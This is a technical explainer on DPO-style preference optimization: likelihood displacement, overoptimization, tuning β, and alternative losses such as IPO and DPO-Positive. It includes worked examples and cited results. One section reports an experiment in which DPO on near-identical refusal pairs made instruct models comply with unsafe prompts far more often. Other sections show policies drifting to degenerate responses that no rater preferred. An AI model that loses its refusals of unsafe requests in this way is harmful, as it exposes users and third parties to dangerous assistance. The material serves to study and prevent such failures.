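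Rafailov and colleagues also describe the problem token by token. One can treat a trained policy as if it assigned a value Q to each possible next token, an estimate of the reward still to come after allowing for the cost of drift. (This Q has nothing to do with the matrix.) The value of a partial response is then

V = β log Σ exp(Q/β)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Most of those tokens never follow that partial response in the data, so their values come entirely from the network's generalization. If the network overvalues one of them, V is too high, and this in turn makes the earlier tokens that lead there look better than they are. The effect is larger for small β, because V then approaches the largest single Q. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning know this problem well. For DPO it remains an interpretation that Rafailov and colleagues did not test separately,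 but it would explain how a policy can rank the pairs in its data correctly and still write poor responses.

### A tree small enough to check

To test whether training uses this freedom, Rafailov and colleagues built a problem small enough to track the probability of every response. Each response is a sequence of three choices with three options each, so there are 27 possible responses. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of these (0-0-0, 1-1-0 and 2-2-2), then trained it on a single comparison in which 1-1-0 was preferred to 0-0-0. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

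All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the data. The preferred sequence could lose much of its probability along with the rejected one. The pattern was similar at all three values of β. One DPO run kept a good deal of probability on the preferred sequence, but three more runs with the same settings divided the probability differently. One would expect this variation if the data don't determine the answer and the outcome depends on chance details of the run.

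Rafailov and colleagues used a single comparison to exaggerate the shortage of data, and they report the results only as plots of individual runs. We therefore can't use the experiment to predict how much probability a language model would lose in this way. It does show that ordinary training, starting from a sensible policy, moves in these directions without anyone constructing a bad optimum by hand.

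### Which unseen responses gain

The null-space argument doesn't show which responses gain the lost probability. Fisch and colleagues study this in a bag-of-words language model, which ignores word order and context. It has one parameter θ per word and picks each word independently with probability proportional to e^θ.

Suppose that the vocabulary is *good*, *clear*, *text* and *mess*, that the preferred response is "good clear text", and that the rejected one is "good clear mess". All parameters start at zero, and the reference policy is this starting point. The words *good* and *clear* appear once in each response, so their effects on the margin cancel. Every gradient step raises the parameter of *text* and lowers that of *mess* by the same amount, and after some training the parameters are (0, 0, t, −t). With Z = 2 + e^t + e^(−t), the probabilities are

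- "good clear text": e^t / Z³
- "good clear mess": e^(−t) / Z³
- "text text text": e^(3t) / Z³

The margin is 2t, so it grows steadily with training:

| t | Margin m | Loss at β = 0.1 | "good clear text" | "good clear mess" | "text text text" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.513 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 | 0.96 |

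The probability of the preferred response rises to a peak of 0.022 at t = log 2 ≈ 0.69, then declines for good even though the loss keeps falling. It declines because *text* takes probability from *good* and *clear*, and the preferred response contains all three words. By t = 5 the policy writes "text text text" 96% of the time. No rater ever saw this response, which consists entirely of the one word that distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one.

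If the rejected response is instead "mess mess mess", which shares no words with the preferred one, training raises *good*, *clear* and *text* equally. The probability of "good clear text" then climbs towards 1/27, or 0.037, and never falls. Fisch and colleagues show that in this model the preferred response loses probability faster when it resembles the rejected one. A single stopping time is therefore a compromise, because by the time the policy has learned enough from pairs with distinct responses, it may already have overoptimized on pairs with similar ones.

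They prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises, which is weaker than their summary's claim that the probabilities of preferred outputs plummet. In the example with *text* and *mess*, the bound is e^(−2t), which starts at 1, far above the actual probability of 0.016. The bound can therefore fall for some time while the actual probability is still rising, as happens in the table.

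A real language model uses context, so it is unlikely to repeat one word forever because of a single preference pair. But it may exaggerate whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. The length effects in the Pythia experiments are consistent with this.

### When preferred responses become less likely

Many researchers have observed that the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fall during DPO training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall for the preferred response "likelihood displacement". Researchers disagree about how much it matters.

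Rafailov and colleagues think some drop in the probability of the responses in the training data is normal, since their forward-KL argument ties it to any movement away from the reference policy. Probabilities also sum to one, so a policy must take probability from those responses to write better ones. They think a small drop may be necessary, and that the harm comes from too large a drop.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers another reason why a decline can be harmless. In its analysis, a gradient step raises a response's probability when the response's true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the current policy implies, and lowers it when the true chance is lower. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore loses probability if the policy implies a 70% chance. The analysis gives no update to a response that never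 appears in the data, but in a neural network the probability of such a response does change, because the same parameters are used for all responses.

Razin and colleagues set out to find where the probability goes. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their first experiments used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees, with a one-token answer. After a short round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and they repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of answers. These are some of the averages:

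| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Largest fall in the preferred answer's probability | Some of the answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah" |

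In the first row the displacement is very large but doesn't matter, because the model has only changed how it spells its answer. In the last two rows, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The effect also appeared in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO, so neither the initial fine-tuning nor DPO's unbounded optimum can be the only cause.

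The explanation that Razin and colleagues give is geometric. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the hidden vector with a vector belonging to that token. Training on a one-token pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first coordinate represents agreement and the second represents emphasis:

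| Token | Vector | Change in score for a unit step along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 |

The direction of the step is (−1, 0) − (−2, 1) = (1, −1). "No" gains 2 points on "Never", which is the purpose of the training. But "Never" is the more negative word, so moving away from it also moves towards agreement, and "Yes" gains 2 points on "No". Training also changes the token vectors, which helps the preferred token, so the net effect depends on the sizes of both changes. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both changes, under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust hidden vectors directly.

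For longer responses, the hidden vectors along the way also matter. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at each position of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each set separately. Sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, in exactly the predicted order, while the sets with the lowest scores made those responses more likely. Edit distance, an earlier proposed measure of how much the wording differs, did not predict displacement.

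In the most serious case, DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often, even though no training pair favoured compliance over refusal. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and used a judge model to mark refusals as preferred. The models had already had some safety training, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, and for those pairs a reward model chose the preferred answer. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

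When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Removing the similar pairs reversed the result under the same loss, which supports their diagnosis. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. They note that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

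Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern without settling how much it matters. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one's falls throughout, as in the bag-of-words model. In its analysis, the outcome also depends on how similar the responses are and how likely they were initially. Yan and colleagues found the same rise and decline in a toy network with four prompts and ten responses, where the lost probability went to the two responses that appeared in no comparison.

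*DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses also drop sharply on test data, and argues that this can harm generalization. The test results make it unlikely that displacement comes only from memorizing the training pairs, but they are weak evidence of harm because Rafailov and colleagues also measured the decline on held-out data and found that quality improved during the first part of it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to take both probabilities to zero, and treats this as an instability to remove by replacing the KL divergence.

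Yan and colleagues come closest to linking the log-probabilities with the quality of a larger model's answers. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using pairs that the model had written itself or pairs from other sources. GPT-4 graded the results, and these are the shares of answers that received full marks:

| | Before DPO | Own responses in both roles | Other sources in both roles |
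|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 32.2% | 37.1% | 26.8% |
| Baichuan2-33B | 44.5% | 47.5% | 46.6% |

Rejected responses lost log-probability most slowly when the model had written both responses, and this setting also had the best scores. A model's own rejected answers start out fairly likely, so their probability has further to fall before it becomes negligible. The 13B results fit well with the idea that a slower decline leads to better scores. But the two kinds of data gave the 33B model almost the same score, and they differ in quality and style as well as origin, so the slower decline may not explain the better scores.

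The two positions are compatible for someone reading the logs of a run. The average log-ratio of preferred responses measures how much probability has left them, and the harm depends on where that probability went. Plotting this average separately from the average for rejected responses helps, because the margin between them can be the same whether the preferred responses are gaining or losing probability. If both averages fall while the win rate rises, there is no reason to intervene. If the win rate stalls, the pairs whose preferred response has lost the most probability are a good place to start. Sampling new answers to those prompts shows whether the policy now writes paraphrases of the preferred response or something the raters would have rejected.

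## Setting the beta coefficient

Raising β usually helps when a run drifts too far from its reference policy, but less than the KL-penalized objective would suggest. β determines how far apart the policy should move two responses only when raters disagree about them. When all the labels agree, β affects only how quickly the margin between them grows. It doesn't directly restrain responses that are missing from the data in either case.

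### What β does to the margin

Suppose 75% of raters prefer the first of two responses. The average DPO loss over their labels is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.75, which means m = ln 3 / β. Because the margin is a difference of log-ratios, e^m is the factor by which the policy has changed the odds of writing the first response rather than the second. At the optimum this factor is 3^(1/β):

| β | Best margin m, in nats | Change in the odds |
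|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 9 times |
| 0.1 | 11 | 59,000 times |
| 0.01 | 110 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ times |

Even at the common beta of 0.1, a three-to-one majority among raters implies an enormous change in the model's odds of producing the preferred response over the rejected one. At 0.01, the margin that minimizes the loss is so large that training may well end before reaching it, in which case the raters' disagreement does little to limit the model's drift from the reference model.

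If every label favours the same response, β sets only the speed at which the margin grows. The bag-of-words model of Fisch and colleagues makes it possible to calculate that speed. In the model, each step of plain gradient descent raises the margin in proportion to β·σ(−βm), the size of the loss's gradient with respect to m. With the constant of proportionality set to 1, reaching a margin of m takes about (e^(βm) + βm − 1)/β² steps:

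| β | Steps to m = 5 | Steps to m = 20 | Steps to m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 88,000 | 2 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | 115 | 840 | 2.2 million |
| 0.01 | 1,010 | 4,200 | 27,000 |

With a large β the margin rises quickly and then almost stops. With a small β it rises slowly but keeps going.

Language models, however, are usually trained with Adam or similar optimizers rather than plain gradient descent. These optimizers divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels the factor β in front of the gradient. A run with β = 0.01 then starts about as fast as one with β = 0.5 but slows down much later. A smaller β therefore tends to produce more drift, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the final KL clearly depended on β for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

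### Why β restrains drift less than in RLHF

In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to responses sampled from the current policy, so it discourages unusual responses soon after the policy starts producing them. A direct loss is computed only on the pairs in the dataset, so only its shape on those pairs can restrain the policy.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, examine this shape by expanding the loss around m = 0, where training begins:

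g(βm) ≈ g(0) + g′(0)·βm + ½·g″(0)·β²m²

The DPO loss is approximately 0.693 − βm/2 + β²m²/8 when the margin m is close to zero. The linear term makes the margin grow, while the squared term pulls it back towards zero and is the only term that could act as the KL penalty.

Whether it does that job depends on where the pairs come from. Let s(y) be the log-ratio log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], so that m = s(y_w) − s(y_l). The gradient of ½m² is then

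[s(y_w) − s(y_l)] · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Suppose both responses are independent samples from the current policy. The average of ∇log π over a policy's own samples is zero, so the cross terms, which multiply one response's log-ratio by the other's gradient, vanish. The remaining terms equal twice the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), a result Nguyen and colleagues credit to Tang and colleagues. Training on pairs sampled from the current policy therefore includes a KL penalty, at least while the margins are small.

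If the responses are sampled from the reference policy, as is usually assumed for a fixed dataset, the cross terms no longer vanish, and the average of ½m² is the variance of s over these responses. This variance measures how unevenly the policy has changed the responses' probabilities, and it can be close to zero even when they have all lost most of their probability.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million times, and training raises its probability to one half while scaling down the probabilities of all other responses by a common factor. The KL divergence is then 6.2 nats, but the variance of s is only 0.0002. A dataset of 100,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy would probably not contain the response, and then every squared margin in the data would be zero. RLHF samples from the policy being trained, so half of its samples would be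 this response.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that on fixed data the squared term can even make things worse. One part of its gradient lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, in proportion to the forward KL. Another part raises the probability of responses with a negative log-ratio, which partly cancels the first. Together, they lower the probability of responses with an above-average log-ratio and raise it for those with a below-average one.

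This still moves probability to responses outside the data in a simple case, where the reference policy gives the compared responses equal probability and each response has its own parameter. Lowering the more likely responses then frees more probability than raising the others takes up, and unseen responses gain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds in this case, though the effect is weaker than the first part of the gradient alone would imply.

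One experiment tested how well the squared term imitates the KL penalty on a problem with four actions. The reference policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy chooses the first action 55% of the time. With β = 0.05, it chooses the second action more than 99.9% of the time. For values of β in this range, a policy was trained to imitate the optimal one, and the gradient of the squared term was compared with that of the KL divergence.

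The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large. As β shrank, their similarity fell quickly and could become negative, in which case a step to reduce the squared term would have increased the KL divergence. The restraint is therefore least reliable at small β, where the policy moves furthest. Nguyen and colleagues propose importance weights as a remedy, a method that belongs with the other losses that limit drift.

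The expansion is also accurate only near the start of training. At βm = 1 it gives a DPO loss of 0.318, close to the true 0.313, but at βm = 5 it gives 1.32, while the true loss is 0.007. So even with fresh pairs, DPO's squared term matches the KL penalty only for small margins. The IPO loss is quadratic, so its expansion is exact for any margin, but the problem with fixed data remains.

### Comparing β across losses and implementations

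The same β restrains the margin more in IPO than in DPO. If one drops the constants and divides each loss by the size of its initial slope, the expansion gives −m + βm²/4 for DPO and −m + βm²/2 for IPO. Near the start of training, IPO therefore behaves like DPO with twice the β. The best value of βm for a pair with many labels shows how the losses differ further out:

| Share of labels for the first response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
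|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100% | unbounded | 1 | 1 or more |

Tang and colleagues attribute such differences to the tail of the loss, meaning its behaviour at large positive margins. A tail that drops quickly to zero (SLiC) or turns upwards (IPO) restrains the policy more than one that declines slowly (DPO). The losses reach similar quality at the same KL, but their best settings could differ a lot in their experiments, so a β that works well for DPO is only a starting point for another loss.

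Some implementations divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For two responses of 200 tokens, this makes the margin 200 times smaller, so β = 20 has the same effect as β = 0.1 in an implementation that sums the token log-ratios. A published β of 5 may then be equivalent to 0.025, which is a weak constraint. Checking whether the code sums or averages the token log-ratios before copying a value avoids this mismatch.

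### Choosing a value

Research runs with ordinary DPO often use β between 0.05 and 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues describe one epoch at 0.05 as a standard configuration and used it to train Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's dialogue data. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) starts from 0.1, with Adam, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Barla and colleagues also used 0.1 for their 7B and 8B models.

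Fisch and colleagues searched much more widely, trying beta values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and trained for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 16, which is more than five passes over their 30,000 pairs. A long run gives the margins more time to grow, so it makes sense to search larger values too.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the KL divergence should respond to β. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The optimal policy then has a mean reward higher by s²/β, and its KL divergence from the reference is s²/(2β²), so halving β quadruples the divergence. If s = 1, the divergence is 2 nats at β = 0.5, 50 nats at 0.1 and 5,000 nats at 0.01.

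The last figure is unrealistic, since real rewards don't have unlimited tails and a short run would end long before the policy got there. The importance-weighted DPO runs of Nguyen and colleagues stopped drifting at a square-root KL of about 5.5 (a KL of about 30 nats) on TL;DR summaries. The calculation is mainly useful for spacing the values in a sweep, which should differ by a constant factor. A factor of about three is enough for a first pass.

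The learning rate complicates comparisons between β values. In the bag-of-words model of Fisch and colleagues, the learning rate and β enter each update as a product. Under plain gradient descent, halving β and doubling the learning rate would leave the first few steps almost unchanged. Under Adam, β mostly cancels out, and early drift depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. If the learning rate is too high, every β in the sweep may overshoot, and the results will be weak evidence about the effect of β.

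A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and train with β = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If the best result is at either end, extend the range.
2. Evaluate several checkpoints from each run, not only the last. With weak regularization, the DPO runs of Nguyen and colleagues peaked after 30% to 40% of the data.
3. Plot the win rates of all the checkpoints against the square root of KL on one graph. If the curves coincide, β only controls how fast a run moves along them. In that case choose the largest β that reaches the peak, because the policy will probably stay near it for longer and a badly timed stop will cost less. If one curve has a clearly higher peak, use its β.
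4. Repeat the best run with half and with twice the learning rate.

If the mean of βm stays far below 1, lowering β further changes very little. The loss is then almost a straight line, so β only rescales the gradient, and Adam removes most of that rescaling. Only the learning rate and the stopping point still control the drift. For example, suppose a run ends with a typical margin of 40. With β = 0.01, βm is 0.4, and the factor σ(−βm) in the gradient has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.40. With β = 0.1 and the same margin, it would have fallen to 0.018.

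It also makes sense to stop lowering β once the peak win rate no longer improves. If the peak comes before the learning rate has finished warming up, lowering the learning rate is more likely to help than changing β again.

### How the best value depends on the data

A β that suits one dataset can be wrong for another with the same prompts. Fisch and colleagues tested this by relabelling pairs of TL;DR summaries with an oracle reward model, which also served as the judge. They built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons. For the DPO-based methods, the best β tended to fall as this percentage rose. IPO's coefficient followed the same pattern.

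The right β depends partly on whether the oracle shares the data's length bias, so a strong bias does not always call for a small β. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the relabelled pairs. When short summaries usually won in the training set, the policy was trained on a preference that the oracle did not share, and a larger β kept it from learning that preference too thoroughly. More drift did less harm when long summaries usually won, because the preference in the data then matched the oracle's.

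If the judge has the same bias as the training labels, a sweep will favour a β that is too small. Fisch and colleagues did only limited checks with different random seeds, so the direction of the relationship is better supported than the exact best value for any one dataset.

Wu and colleagues found that the best β also depends on how different the two responses in each pair are. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue data, which has about 170,000 comparisons. The "low gap" version used the original pairs. For the "high gap" version, they kept each preferred response and replaced the rejected one with a response from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. They measured win rates by having GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. On the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the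 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, raising β tended to improve it.

Differences in rater agreement may explain this. When one response is obviously better, the labels are nearly unanimous, so the margin that minimizes the loss is very large or infinite, and a small β does little to slow the margin's growth. Raters disagree more often when the responses are close, and their conflicting labels limit the margin by themselves.

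However, the experiment changed more than the size of the gap. Every rejected response in the high-gap data came from the same small model, so the policy could separate the pairs by recognizing that model's style. Wu and colleagues also treat a small gap as a sign of high-quality data, but when two responses are nearly equal, the label may reflect a fine distinction or be almost random.

### Adjusting β during training

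Since real datasets mix easy and difficult pairs, Wu and colleagues propose to change β as training goes on. Their method, β-DPO, starts from an ordinary value β₀ and does the following for each batch:

1. Compute M_i = β₀m_i, the difference in implicit reward, for every pair i.
2. Update a running mean M₀ and a running standard deviation of these differences. The old value gets 90% of the weight and the new batch gets 10%.
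3. Keep 80% of the pairs, sampled without replacement. The sampling weights follow a normal curve centred on M₀, so pairs with an unusually high or low M_i are the most likely to drop out.
4. Set β = β₀ · [1 + α(M̄ − M₀)], where M̄ is the batch's mean difference and α controls how strongly β responds.
5. Take an ordinary DPO step with this β.

With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1, a batch with a mean difference of 1.5 gets β = 0.13, and one with a mean difference of 0.5 gets β = 0.07. The method adds almost no computation, because DPO already calculates these differences. In the sensitivity tests, performance was usually best with α between 0.6 and 1.

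Wu and colleagues use ρ for the share of pairs kept when they describe the filter, but apparently for the share removed in their sensitivity tests. In those tests, ρ = 0.3 worked best for the 2.8B model and 0.5 for the 410M model, and Wu and colleagues interpret the higher value as stricter filtering.

On the dialogue data, the adjustment of β and the filter each raised the win rate, and the combination did best:

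| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| DPO with batch-level β | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| DPO with filtering | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Results on larger models were less consistent. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.0% to 23.6% for a Mistral 7B model and from 40.4% to 43.4% for a Llama-3 8B model. The raw win rate rose by less than a point for Llama and fell from 21.6% to 20.4% for Mistral. With 805 prompts, each raw win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these runs are too noisy to confirm or rule out a small benefit.

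The method also may not work as its motivation suggests. M₀ follows the average difference in the data, so the average β stays close to β₀ whether the dataset consists of easy or difficult pairs. The method therefore does not find the right β for a dataset, and choosing β₀ still requires a sweep.

A batch-level β cannot treat easy and difficult pairs differently, because every pair in a batch gets the same value. Random batches also differ little from one another. If 40% of the dataset is high-gap, the high-gap share of a 64-pair batch has a standard deviation of only 6 percentage points, so β varies mostly with small random differences between batches.

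Giving each pair its own β would solve this problem, but it worked badly. Wu and colleagues replaced M̄ in the formula with the pair's own M_i and trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data:

| Share of high-gap pairs | Fixed β | Batch-level β | Per-pair β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 34.9% | 16.8% |

They attribute the failure to outliers, which get extreme values of β and then become more extreme through training. The formula can also produce a negative β. With the settings in the numerical example, a pair with M_i = −2 would get β = −0.08, which reverses the loss and trains the model to favour the rejected response. An implementation therefore needs a lower limit on β.

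The per-pair β still performed poorly when the reward differences came from an explicit reward model. Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 8B with SimPO, a related loss without a reference policy. With one such reward model, the length-controlled win rate was 53.7% for a fixed β, 54.9% for a batch-level β and 49.1% for a per-pair β.

The rule may also increase the influence of bad labels. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues improved results by removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients. They suggest that these pairs, which have the smallest reward differences, are especially likely to have flipped labels. But their formula lowers β when the reward difference is small, to permit larger updates. The filter removes some of these pairs, which may be one reason the rule and the filter work better together.

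In the mixture experiment, the composition of the data mattered more than how β was set. When the share of high-gap pairs rose from 30% to 40%, the win rate of ordinary DPO dropped from 48.0% to 29.2%, and the batch-level adjustment recovered less than 6 points. The fixed-β runs apparently used the default of 0.1, although Wu and colleagues had found that larger values work better on high-gap data. A fixed β tuned for each mixture would have been a fairer comparison. On the original dialogue data, they report that a changing β beat a fixed one across their settings.

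## Losses that limit drift

Changing β alters how fast and how far the margins grow, but DPO still compares only the two responses in each pair. Four alternative losses are designed to limit drift more directly, without a separate reward model. IPO gives the margin a fixed target, DPO-Positive penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability, importance weighting gives less weight to pairs that the policy is no longer likely to generate, and ConfPO trains on only some of the tokens in each response. All four take about as much compute as DPO.

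### IPO: a target for the margin

IPO minimizes (m − T)², where T is the target margin, which is 1/(2τ) in the original version and 1/β in the DAA version. The loss uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO.

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference between IPO and DPO with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, where all raters prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives that response a probability of 1, whatever the coefficient. IPO's optimum gives it a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.99 for τ = 0.1, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.51 for τ = 10.

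In one experiment, small policies were trained on three responses, with one preference label for each pair and a consistent ranking. Over 18,000 steps, DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every regularization strength τ tested, while IPO with a large τ stayed near the reference policy.

In an example with four responses and partly cyclic preferences, they report that DPO led to a worse response than IPO did. This is surprising because, if the data contain every pair equally often, an exact Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, and IPO's response has the most, beating each of the others 75% of the time. The DPO result may come from the particular sample of labels or from incomplete training.

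Because it pulls margins back towards the target, the loss can penalize a correctly ranked pair as heavily as a misranked one. With T = 10, margins of 25 and −5 add the same amount to the loss, and the gradient pushes equally hard to shrink the first and raise the second.

### Why one target for every pair causes trouble

IPO has the same target for close calls and obvious ones, which matters when responses form a ranking. Suppose raters prefer B to A and C to B. Let a be the margin of B over A, and b the margin of C over B. The loss is

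(a − T)² + (b − T)²

which is zero at a = b = T. The log-ratios of the best and worst responses then differ by 2T. Now add a label that C beats A. The other two labels already imply it, but its margin is a + b and its target is still T:

(a − T)² + (b − T)² + (a + b − T)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a + b = 2T and a + 2b = 2T. The solution is a = b = 2T/3, so the difference between the best and worst responses shrinks from 2T to 4T/3.

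Fisch and colleagues prove the general result that, with a target of 1/τ, the range for n ranked responses shrinks from (n − 1)/τ to 2(n − 1)/(nτ) once the data include every implied comparison. The range falls from 2/τ to 4/(3τ) for three responses, and from 9/τ to 1.8/τ for ten. In the DAA version with β = 0.1, the range for three responses falls from 20 nats to 13.3. Training on the two neighbouring pairs would multiply the odds of writing C rather than A by 485 million, and adding the label that C beats A reduces that factor to about 620,000.

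Fisch and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a direct observation that C beats A should increase confidence in C. When they solved a three-response example numerically, DPO with a forward-KL penalty gave almost the same policy with and without the extra label.

However, the smaller range is optimal under IPO's own objective, which defines a response's reward as its probability of beating a random response. If A, B and C are equally likely, and a response has an even chance against itself, C wins 5/6 of the time and A wins 1/6. Dividing the difference of 2/3 by τ gives an optimal range of 2/(3τ), which is 4T/3 because Azar and colleagues' target T is 1/(2τ). The full set of comparisons therefore gives the correct range, and the two neighbouring pairs alone give one that is too large. Azar and colleagues' derivation assumes that both responses in a pair are random draws, so A is compared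 with C as often as with B.

IPO's main weakness is that its result depends on which pairs the developers chose to compare. Developers who have ranked lists of responses can reduce this problem by drawing pairs at random from each list. Pairing only neighbouring responses would widen the range, especially for prompts with longer lists.

Azar and colleagues did not test IPO on language models. *ConfPO* (Yoon et al., 2025) compared released checkpoints of several methods on two Mistral 7B and two Llama-3 8B models. IPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.9 to 7.7 points below DPO's on all four models. Its raw win rate was lower for the Mistral models and slightly higher for the Llama models. Each result comes from a single checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't show whether IPO's quality declined less than DPO's during training. The results do suggest that a finite target alone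 doesn't reliably improve quality.

### DPO-Positive: protecting the preferred response

IPO fixes the difference between two log-ratios, but both can still fall together. Pal and colleagues addressed this in *Smaug* (2024) with a loss called DPO-Positive:

L = −log σ( β · [ m − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x)) ] )

The added term is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference policy. If its probability falls below that level, the term reduces the margin by λ times the fall. The loss needs no log-probabilities beyond those that DPO already computes, but it adds a second coefficient to tune.

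In the first worked example, the preferred response had a log-ratio of −1 and the rejected one had −11. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss was 0.313. DPO-Positive with λ = 5 reduces the effective margin from 10 to 5, which raises the loss to 0.474. With λ = 50, the effective margin is −40 and the loss is 4.02, as high as if the model had strongly favored the rejected response. While the preferred response is below its starting probability, raising its log-probability by 1 lowers the loss as much as lowering the rejected response's log-probability by 1 + λ.

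The method is meant for pairs with nearly identical responses, such as two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as a response to the finding that DPO can lose accuracy on preference data with small edit distances. But edit distance may not be the best way to identify the pairs at risk, since it did not predict likelihood displacement in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

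In the four-word bag-of-words model, the penalty would limit drift but not prevent it. DPO training on "good clear text" over "good clear mess" eventually raised the probability of "text text text" to 96%. The penalty would stay inactive until the preferred response fell back to its starting probability of 1/64, at a margin of about 2.9. By then "text text text" would already have a probability of 28%. With λ = 5 and small gradient steps, training would then hold the preferred response near 1/64 while the margin kept growing. The probability of "text text text" would level off at about 35%, still 22 times that of the preferred response.

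The protection is weaker still in a language model, because any single response is so unlikely. A log-probability of −40 means a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even if the preferred responses stay at that level, the policy can redistribute almost all of its probability among other responses. The loss still has no finite optimum, since the rejected response's log-ratio can fall without limit.

A large λ could also block useful changes, because a model can improve while its preferred responses lose some probability. The penalty works against that loss, or encourages the model to memorize the training responses, so that their probabilities stay up while those of similar responses fall. It is therefore better to choose λ by measured win rates than by how well it preserves the preferred responses' log-probabilities.

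### Importance weighting: using old data in place of fresh samples

DPO's built-in restraint works properly only on pairs sampled from the current policy, and sampling new pairs throughout training is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues instead reweight the old ones. If the reference policy writes a response 10% of the time and the current policy writes it 40% of the time, counting each copy in the data four times makes up for the difference. A pair contains two responses, so its weight is the product of two such ratios:

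w = [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The new loss is −w · log σ(βm), and the same weight works for IPO. Since DPO already computes all four probabilities, the weight requires negligible extra computation.

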